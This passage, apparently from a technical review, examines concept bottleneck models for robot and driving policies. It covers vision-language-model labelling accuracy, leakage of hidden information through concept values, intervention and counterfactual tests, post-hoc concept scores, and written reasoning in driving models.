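The instruction to answer 0 when uncertain changes what the concepts mean. If the closed microwave hides the bread, "bread inside microwave" is labeled 0, so the concept means "bread visibly inside microwave". The tree can adapt because it learns from labels that follow the same convention. On a road, an annotator following this instruction would label a child half hidden behind a van as absent if it was uncertain. A developer should decide for each concept what an uncertain annotator should answer.

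### What the kitchen robot achieved

The researchers measured the completion rate, the share of a task's skill choices that the policy gets right before its first mistake. Heating bread takes seven skills, so a policy that makes its first mistake on the fifth scores 4/7, or 57%. The table shows averages over five training runs. Every method also received information from the previous step.

| Method | Fruit and snacks | Heating bread | Cola | Coffee |
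|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM chooses the skill directly | 43% | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| Label-free CBM | 34% | 12% | 36% | 13% |
| VLG-CBM | 56% | 29% | 25% | 17% |
| ConceptTree's concepts with a linear classifier | 100% | 80% | 87% | 18% |
| ConceptTree | 95% | 85% | 95% | 37% |

In three of the four tasks in *ConceptTree*, the concept layer contributed more than the decision tree, although the paper stresses the tree's benefit. The variant with a linear classifier uses the same list of concepts as Label-free CBM and makes decisions in the same way, but its concept layer learns differently. This change raised the completion rate by 52 to 68 points in every task except coffee. Replacing the linear classifier with a tree raised it by 5 points for bread, 8 for cola and 19 for coffee, but lowered it by 5 for fruit and snacks.

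Another experiment changed only the labels in ConceptTree, replacing GPT-5.1's yes-or-no answers with CLIP similarity scores. On recorded images, performance dropped substantially in all four tasks, and the trees grew larger. This is good evidence that yes-or-no answers are more useful than similarity scores for labeling object states and relations. The paper does not compare GPT-5.1's answers with human labels, so it is unclear how many were correct.

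Better labels cannot supply information that is missing from the image. Without the previous step's concepts, ConceptTree's completion rate for heating bread fell from 85% to 36%. In this task, the robot has to close the microwave with the bread inside, switch it on, and then open it again. The camera image probably looks almost the same when the robot has to switch the microwave on as when it has to open it. Only the previous step distinguishes the two moments, because the door was open one step before the first and closed one step before the second.

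The completion rates also overstate what the robot could do alone. Each task has one fixed order of skills, so a script that ran the skills in that order without using the camera would score 100%. When a policy chose wrongly, the researchers recorded the error and executed the correct skill, so the robot never had to recover from a mistake. The coffee result is especially uncertain, with five test episodes and a standard deviation of 17 points between training runs.

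### Correcting one concept in the tree

In one bread-heating episode, the bread was already in the open microwave, but the robot chose to open the microwave again. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, but the tree required more than 0.578. Raising the value to 1 made the robot correctly choose to close the microwave. In the fruit-and-snacks task, the value for "cabinet door open" was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29, so the robot tried to open a cabinet that was already open. Correcting that value also fixed the choice.

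The researchers compare the tree's path with the most similar path that ends in the right skill. The concept to correct is the one tested where the two paths split. An engineer therefore doesn't have to check all 21 concepts, but somebody has to know which skill was right. The paper gives individual examples and does not count how many errors a single correction would fix.

The thresholds also make the values harder to read. A supervisor would take 0.555 to mean that the bread is probably inside, yet the tree treated it as outside. A display could show which side of the threshold a value falls on, but one tree can test the same concept against different thresholds in different places.

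The weight λ affects the completion rate here too. With the best tree depth for each setting, the rate for coffee rose from 44% at λ = 0 to 80% at λ = 1. For cola, it was highest at λ = 0.05 and fell to about 75% at the largest weights. The researchers suggest that L_skill helps when stages of a task look alike, but can distort the concept values in easier tasks. L_skill pulls the concept values towards whatever predicts the expert's choice, which may compensate for labels that miss a subtle difference. The robot could then work better, but its concepts may match their names less well.

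### Adding concepts to a driving model from detections

*Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, used detectors and rules to add a concept layer to an already trained driving model. Grounding models, which locate objects from a description, and segmentation models process each frame of the driving model's original training data, and software combines their output into concept labels. The new layer learns from these labels, and the model's control signals can then be explained in terms of the concepts.

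This design makes it easy to change the concepts. Suppose a rule counts a cyclist as close if the cyclist's box fills at least a fifth of the image height. An engineer who wants an earlier warning can lower the fraction to a tenth and recompute the label for every frame. To add a new kind of object, such as an electric scooter, the engineer has to run the grounding model on the images again with the new word. In both cases the concept layer needs retraining, but nobody has to relabel frames by hand or record new drives. With human labels, a new definition of "close" would mean paying annotators to go through the footage again.

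Peng tested the approach on a transformer-based driving model and reports accuracy similar to or better than the original model's. This is encouraging for driving, but it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because CW-Net drove almost exactly like its original planner even though its concept estimates were quite inaccurate. An engineer would still need to compare a sample of the generated labels with the images.

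### Learning from masks that are often wrong

*CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration) assumes that its labels contain errors. Its concepts are masks of the pixels that belong to an object. For the task "open the microwave door", GPT-4 names the microwave door handle as the object to look for. Grounded-SAM2, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM2, then marks the handle in the first image of an attempt and tracks it through the remaining images.

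The policy has to predict these masks from the images of a camera on the robot's wrist rather than receiving them as input. CDE adds the prediction error to the training loss, which trains the network to represent the object. It also adds the error to the reward, which sends the robot to places where the object is visible but the network cannot yet predict its mask. Grupen, by contrast, kept concept errors out of the reward.

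The object often leaves the wrist camera's view, so the network learns one representation for when the object is visible and another for when it is not. The policy switches to the second when the predicted mask has very few pixels. After training, the robot no longer needs Grounded-SAM2.

The researchers compared each mask with the simulator's true mask by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A perfect mask scores 1. The average score was 0.91 for lifting a block and 0.66 for a light switch, but 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a stove knob. For the knob, the model marked the wrong thing or nothing. These scores are for masks made from each image separately, so the masks the software tracked during training may have been somewhat better or worse.

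With these masks, CDE learned better than every alternative in four of the five simulated tasks, including the knob. The alternatives included a policy that received the masks as an extra image channel and policies with a general reward for novelty. In a test of design variants, CDE averaged 88% success over the five tasks, while a version without the extra reward averaged 44%.

The researchers also damaged true masks by flipping random pixels. Even with masks that were 25% accurate, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time in every task, while the success rate of the policy that received the masks as input fell as low as 30%. Random errors are easier to handle than those of Grounded-SAM2, because they vary from frame to frame and partly cancel out, while a model that mistakes one knob for another tends to do so every time.

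CDE is a good way to train a robot when labels are poor, but it does not make the robot's decisions readable. The policy acts on its internal representation of the image, and the predicted mask is mostly a side output. Almost none of the pixels marked as the knob belonged to it, so the benefit is very unlikely to have come from the mask showing where the knob was. A concept bottleneck needs more accurate labels than CDE because its labels define what a supervisor will read.

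### How accurate are the labels on driving scenes?

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026) tested more than 25 VLMs on short sequences of images from a moving car. The models answered seven multiple-choice questions: whether the car is moving, in which direction, how fast, whether it is speeding up or slowing down, whether it is following another vehicle, whether there is a traffic light, and whether the road curves.

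The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% of the questions correctly. The models detected static objects well but struggled with motion and changes over time. Accuracy levelled off at three or four frames, so longer sequences did not solve this.

People did not do much better. Three people who saw the same collages of still images as the models reached at most 56%, and five who saw animated images reached at most 65%. The task is hard partly because the border between "high" and "very high" speed is difficult to judge from pictures. A developer would not need to ask most of the questions, because the car's log already contains the answers. But a model that cannot detect from a sequence of images that its own car is slowing down will probably also have trouble detecting when the car ahead slows down.

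GPT-4o scored 42%, compared with 55% for the smaller GPT-4o-Mini, because it often chose "none of the above". This could be an advantage for labelling if its other answers are reliable, since the developer can have a person label the frames it left unanswered.

A model may also answer correctly without locating the right object. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether models can locate the objects on which each answer depends. On questions about motion, InternVL3.5-8B was right 75% of the time about whether such objects were present, but it did not locate all the necessary objects for any of the 1,109 questions. On questions about spatial relations, it was right about presence 88% of the time but located all the necessary objects for 0.23% of the questions. Results so close to zero may partly reflect a problem with the coordinate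 format, and models from the Gemma and Qwen families did much better on spatial relations. Still, a developer who checks only the yes-or-no answers would miss this kind of failure.

The annotator's input can introduce another error. *Poutine* gave Qwen2.5-VL three camera frames from the last second, the car's past path, and the path it was about to take over the next five seconds. The paper reports that including the future path made the labels much more consistent with the driving. That is useful for a model that learns to describe and drive at once, but risky for a concept bottleneck. If the input shows that the car is about to brake, the annotator may report a pedestrian to explain the braking. The concept labels then partly contain the action they are supposed to explain. Leaving the future path out of the input avoids this.

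### What people still have to do

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, divided the labelling of 416,119 frames of unusual driving situations between people, pretrained models and rules.

| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| Weather, visibility and type of road | Qwen3-VL |
| Traffic events, such as construction | People |
| Which objects matter for the decision, and in what order | People |
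| Outline of each object | SAM3, from a point marked by a person |
| Type of object and text on signs | Qwen3-VL |
| Colour of a traffic light | A colour rule applied to the detected light |
| Direction from the car | A rule applied to the object's box |
| Position relative to lanes and junctions | People |
| What a road user is doing and will probably do next | People |

People still did most of the labeling of states, relations to the road and motion, where pretrained models are weakest. Models and rules took over drawing outlines and describing things visible in a single image.

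Bao and colleagues tested each automatic tool before labelling at scale. People then reviewed a random half of the context and traffic-event labels. A second annotator checked every choice and ranking of important objects, and a third settled serious disagreements. The researchers also looked for recurring errors in the longer model-written texts, changed the prompts and generated the texts again.

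*FSDAM* (2025), which models where drivers look, used GPT-4o only to draft its captions, and two experts then reviewed each one. They checked its format and whether it mentioned only things visible in the image, avoided using information from later than it should, and gave a concrete cue, such as a brake light, as the reason. *Poutine* used no human checking, which made labelling cheap but left the labels' error rate unknown.

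Checking a random sample of labels works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a model labels 10,000 frames for "pedestrian stepping into the lane", which is true in 50 of them. It finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly applies the label to 1% of the other frames. Nearly 99% of its labels are then correct, but about 100 of its 140 positive labels are wrong. A person can check all 140 in a few minutes. The ten missed frames are much harder to find because they are scattered among 9,860 frames labelled "absent". A random sample of 200 of those would usually contain none of them.

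A developer therefore has to look for missed cases where they are likely, such as frames just before hard braking or frames on which two annotators disagree. LICORICE's ensemble can help find doubtful frames, but not the mistakes that all its predictors learned from the same VLM. To find those, the developer needs at least a small set of frames that people have labelled independently, with enough positive examples of each concept to measure how many the model misses.

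## When the concept layer does not show what the policy acts on

Even with accurate labels, a concept layer can misrepresent why a car braked. The concept values can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called leakage. The list of concepts can omit something that good driving depends on. The action head can also receive inputs that bypass the concept layer. An incomplete list tends to cause the other two problems, because training then rewards leakage and developers have a reason to add inputs.

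### A distance hidden in a percentage

Suppose a driving policy has a single concept, "stopped vehicle ahead". The recorded driver brakes if a stopped vehicle is closer than 45 metres and otherwise drives on. In the frames that contain a stopped vehicle, its distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 metres. The true concept value is 1 in all of these frames, so the action head cannot use it to predict in which of them the driver brakes.

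Joint training can find a way around this. The concept predictor g can learn to return

value = 0.99 − distance in metres / 1,000.

A vehicle 30 metres away then gets a value of 0.96, and one 60 metres away gets 0.93. The head learns to brake above 0.945. A supervisor who saw 96% and 93% on a screen would think the model was about equally confident in both cases, but the car brakes in the first and drives on in the second. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because both values count as a correct "yes".

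The concept loss does little to prevent this leakage. With the usual log loss, concept values spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.99 give a loss about 0.05 higher per frame than a constant 0.99. A head that can recover the distance from those values has almost no loss when predicting whether to brake, compared with about 0.69 per frame for a head that predicts at chance without the distance. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight of the concept loss, is above about 15.

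Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head removes the information about distance, since 0.93 and 0.96 both become 1. But the car must then brake either for all stopped vehicles, including those 90 metres away, or for none, and in both cases it disagrees with the driver half the time. Rounding also removes information about uncertainty. If a van in deep shadow gets 0.45, the head receives 0, which gives it no basis for slowing the car as a precaution.

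A better repair is to add the concept "stopped vehicle within 45 metres", which software can label from recorded positions.

### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the knee x-ray models of Koh and colleagues with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared these models with a head that received the concept's true value. A model that uses a concept only in its stated meaning should do about as well as that head. The table gives typical errors in the arthritis grade for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

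| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with true values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model predicted the grade almost as well with concept 10 alone as with all ten concepts, even though the true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly. Most of the useful information in the unit for concept 10 must therefore have been something other than the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that achieves the goals of concept bottlenecks.

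They also mapped which parts of the bird photographs influenced each concept. Even with independent training, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. The researchers acknowledge that the mapping methods may partly explain these results. The labels are another likely cause, because they were the same for every bird of a species, so a network could infer the leg colour by recognising the species from any part of the body. Independent training keeps the action from distorting the concepts, but it doesn't ensure that g detects them from the right evidence.

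A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. They then froze g and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two outputs. The true concept values contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

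g was not trained to separate odd digits from even ones, but its output depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, and that resemblance differs between digits. A head can therefore learn to treat 0.02 and 0.05 differently, even though both values mean "not a 4".

In another experiment, the task was to decide whether at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, and the bottleneck had units for only two of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network that received the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two named units also encoded the third concept. Adding an extra unnamed unit did not solve the problem, because the third concept didn't reliably end up there and the named units still encoded information beyond their own concepts.

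Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that rounding does not fully prevent leakage. Even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random divisions of the data, can together carry considerable information about an image. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats rounded, independently trained bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition. Independent training probably accounts for the difference, since a head trained only on true concept values has had no chance to learn to use the information in g's mistakes.

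### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the braking example, suppose half of all frames contain a stopped vehicle, and the driver brakes in half of those and in no other frames. The uncertainty about braking is then 0.81 bits. Knowing the true concept value removes 0.31 bits, while knowing the leaky value, which also contains the distance, removes all 0.81. The extra 0.5 bits are leakage from the task into the concept.

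A second score measures how much information each concept value contains about the other concepts, beyond what their true values share. The researchers report that their two scores predict how models respond to interventions much better than earlier measures. They list four main causes of leakage: concept representations that can hold too much information, an incomplete concept list, a head whose form doesn't suit the task, and too little weight on the concept labels.

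Both scores require a test set with true concept values, so a developer who uses a vision-language model as the annotator needs some independently labelled frames for this purpose too. The experiments used classifiers rather than policies. Of the tests on acting policies described so far, Grupen's test with true concept values in the game Clean Up comes closest to measuring leakage.

Replacing the concept names with random words can also detect leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* applies this test to VLG-CBM, whose original version labels each concept only on images of the class it belongs to. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM still identified birds about as accurately as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per decision. A word marked "present" only on pictures of crows is just another label for "crow". Labeling "pedestrian ahead"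 only in frames where the driver brakes would be the same mistake in driving.

### Remedies, including concepts taken from the model

One remedy adds a second prediction to training. Normally, g's value for a concept has to predict whether the concept is true. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also requires the concept's label to predict g's value. In the braking example, the best single prediction for "stopped vehicle ahead: true" is about 0.945, and any other value adds to the loss. This pushes the values together and removes the information they carry about distance.

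Researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan address the concept list instead. People and language models often propose concepts that the images don't show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. Their method, published in March 2026, extracts concepts that a trained network already uses:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the trained network's activity as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time, proposes candidate concepts.
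2. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and gives the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each named concept.
4. A new concept layer learns from those labels, and a simple classifier makes the decision from its output.

The third step is necessary because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 44 dollars for the 278 bird concepts. Producing the same labels by hand would take about 77 hours at one second per value.

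The researchers limit leakage by restricting how many concepts contribute to a decision. They count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total absolute contribution. In the braking decision from the first section, the contributions are 3.6, 1.6 and 0.3. The first two make up only 94.5%, so the count is three. The table compares the original networks with versions that need five concepts on average.

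| Images | Original network | Five concepts per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects | 76.2% | 72.2% |

These were the best results among the concept models tested, but random words still did much better than chance. When each bird decision used ten or more concepts, the real concepts were hardly better than random ones. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), lead researcher Antonio De Santis acknowledges that opaque models remain more accurate. The team is considering adding bottleneck layers to stop the remaining leakage.

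*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from a pretrained image network, and uses a language model to discard those that describe only the background. For a car, the drawback of extracted concepts is that they may not match the specification. If a planner has never learned to represent cyclists, no method can extract "close to cyclist" from it. An engineer would learn something from its absence, but the display would still lack the concept.

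### Tests for a decorative layer

The most common test is to overwrite a concept and watch the action. If the action doesn't change for any concept in any scene, it doesn't depend on the concept layer. A change shows that the concept has some influence, as in the LICORICE experiments, but not that the action depends on the concept's stated meaning. The leaky car passes this test because setting "stopped vehicle ahead" to 0 makes it drive on and setting it to 1 makes it brake. But setting it to 1 makes the car brake even for a vehicle 80 metres away, because the head treats 1 as meaning that the vehicle is very close.

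Interventions also can't show that the concepts are the only influence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a bird classifier trained with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units beside them. The classifier still responded well to corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network while overwriting 22 of its inner units with true concept values. Those units were not trained to predict the concepts and did not form a bottleneck, but correcting them afterwards improved the network's answers.

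One way to test whether a policy bypasses its concept layer is to remove side inputs, such as the past measurements in the model of Echterhoff and colleagues. But a network may fail on a blank input only because it never received one in training. Substituting values from another drive is safer, though they may not fit the rest of the scene. Retraining without the input avoids both problems but produces a different policy, which may rely on the concepts more than the original did.

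A counterfactual scene changes the world instead of the concept layer. In a simulator, an engineer can move the stopped vehicle from 30 to 60 metres away and change nothing else. "Stopped vehicle ahead" is true in both scenes. If the car brakes only in the first, and no listed concept has changed, the distance must have reached the head through leakage or a bypass. The engineer can tell which by copying the concept values from the first scene into the second. In a true bottleneck, the car will now brake. If it still drives on, the distance is reaching the head through a bypass.

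This test covers the whole chain from sensors to action, including errors in g that interventions miss. It would also have shown whether the planner in the CW-Net cyclist test was ignoring the cyclist. But it covers only the scenes someone thinks to build, and an edited scene can change more than intended. For example, removing a van also removes its shadow and reveals the road behind it.

### Testing for concepts after training

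Other methods leave the policy as it is. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) presents BaTCAVe, which tests a trained network for a concept. An engineer collects example inputs with the concept and others without it, then runs both sets through the network. The method looks for the direction in the network's activation space that leads from the examples without the concept to those with it. For each test input, it calculates whether a small step in that direction would make the chosen action more likely or stronger.

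The score is the share of test inputs for which a step towards the concept favours the action. If a step towards "dark object" favours "avoid obstacle" in 80 of 100 images, the score is 0.8. Several directions may separate the two sets equally well, so the method samples many and reports how much the score varies. Sagar and colleagues advise trusting a score only if the two sets separate cleanly and the score varies little.

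The researchers tested BaTCAVe on a small wheeled robot trained on 350 images to avoid an orange box. Many of the 20 engineering students they surveyed expected the network to have learned the colour orange, but BaTCAVe's results suggested that it had learned darkness. When the researchers gradually changed the brightness of the box, the network's confidence changed too. When they retrained only the network's last layer instead of the whole network, orange became more important relative to darkness.

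This method needs far fewer labels than a bottleneck, because each concept requires only two sets of examples. The brightness test, a simple counterfactual scene, provides most of the evidence that the action depends on darkness. The score alone is weaker evidence, because it measures how often a concept pushes the action in one direction but not how strongly. A tiny effect in every image scores 1, which is higher than the 0.6 for a large effect in 60% of images. In a driving simulator, "black", which represented the road, scored only 3% to 5% higher than "green", so the scores provide little evidence that the policy was following the road.

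BaTCAVe also detects only the concepts that somebody tests for. If nobody had thought to test for darkness, the robot would still seem to avoid orange boxes. Some concepts, such as distant traffic cones that cover only a few pixels, are hard to test for.

### Predictions that never reach the action

*GIFT* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses named quantities only to train the network. Its robot policies learn to predict the shape of the scene, the position of the gripper relative to relevant objects, and the image region where the robot should act. The network computes these predictions and the action from the same early layers, but it does not use the predictions as inputs to the action, so developers can remove the prediction outputs before deployment.

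On four tasks with real robot arms, this training raised successes from 14 to 23 out of 40 for one type of policy and from 21 to 35 out of 40 for another. Feeding two of the predictions, the gripper relations and the region, into the action lowered one policy's success rate from 79.6% to 76.7% in a simulated benchmark with changed cameras, lighting and layouts. The success rates of the other two policies fell by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

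Labelling takes a lot of work outside a simulator. For 400 real demonstrations, an object detector and a segmentation model proposed object outlines, which annotators checked and corrected. A depth camera supplied the objects' positions, and another model estimated their orientations.

Despite all these labels, the predictions cannot explain the policy's actions, because no action depends on them. They can still help an engineer find faults, since an error in the shared layers may well affect both the prediction and the movement. In one failure, the robot had to pick up a yellow and white mug, but the prediction pointed to a plain white one. The results also weaken one argument for bottlenecks, since a developer who wants concept labels only for better performance doesn't need to route the action through the predicted concepts.

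### Reasons written in words

Some newer models, such as NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1, write out their reasoning before they act. Such a model might write "the van ahead has stopped and the left lane is free, so change lanes" and then output a path. Written reasoning isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so it can describe unusual situations for which no developer would have prepared one.

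Training requires a written reason for each recorded manoeuvre, which a person can write or a vision-language model can draft. If the model receives the car's future path, as it did for *Poutine*, a policy trained on its text may learn to write plausible justifications for actions it would have taken anyway.

The model usually chooses its path using both the text and the camera images, so the images are a bypass, like side inputs to a concept layer. A developer can train the model to keep its text and path consistent, but the path may still not depend on the text, because both may follow from the images. An engineer can test for this dependence by replacing "the left lane is free" with "the left lane is blocked" and leaving the images unchanged. If the car changes lanes anyway, the sentence did not determine the manoeuvre. If it stays in its lane, the text influences the path, but the original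 sentence may still have left out something important in the images.

Restricting the model to its own text would make the text a bottleneck that has to contain every distance and speed needed to steer. The text could also leak information, because the choice between two equivalent phrases can encode it, just as the choice between 0.93 and 0.96 can.

### The case for bottlenecks and the case against

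The main argument for a true bottleneck is that people can act on its explanations. Zabounidis and colleagues, for example, located the fault in their tag robots by correcting the concepts, which an engineer cannot do with any post-hoc score.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a strict bottleneck performs badly when they are. With 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. An extra loss term trained the larger model to answer correctly when all its concepts were set to their true values. Its concept estimates were about as accurate as the strict bottleneck's. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and argues that a partial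 explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

This is persuasive for bird photographs, but for a car much depends on what the unnamed units contain. The difference of almost 26 percentage points shows that they determine the output in many cases, and a supervisor cannot tell which. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local tissue sample, but also has a hidden encoding of whether the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade may then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts, but sets the problem aside because it affects all neural networks. A safety assessor still has to deal with it, because finding shortcuts is a major reason for having a concept layer.

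Post-hoc methods leave the policy unchanged, so they do not reduce its accuracy, and they need few labels. After a crash, an investigator can also use them to test a concept that nobody had thought of when the car was built, whereas a bottleneck would need new labels and retraining. Sagar and colleagues add that it makes little sense to discard opaque networks that perform well.

A post-hoc score can be wrong without any visible effect on the car, and nobody can use it to correct a decision while the car is moving. An experiment like the brightness test gives direct evidence about the policy without depending on the score. Engineers and investigators have time to build the scenes for such an experiment, but a safety driver needs a correct reason within a second. A bottleneck can supply one if its concept list is nearly complete and someone has run the same kind of experiment on its named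 values.
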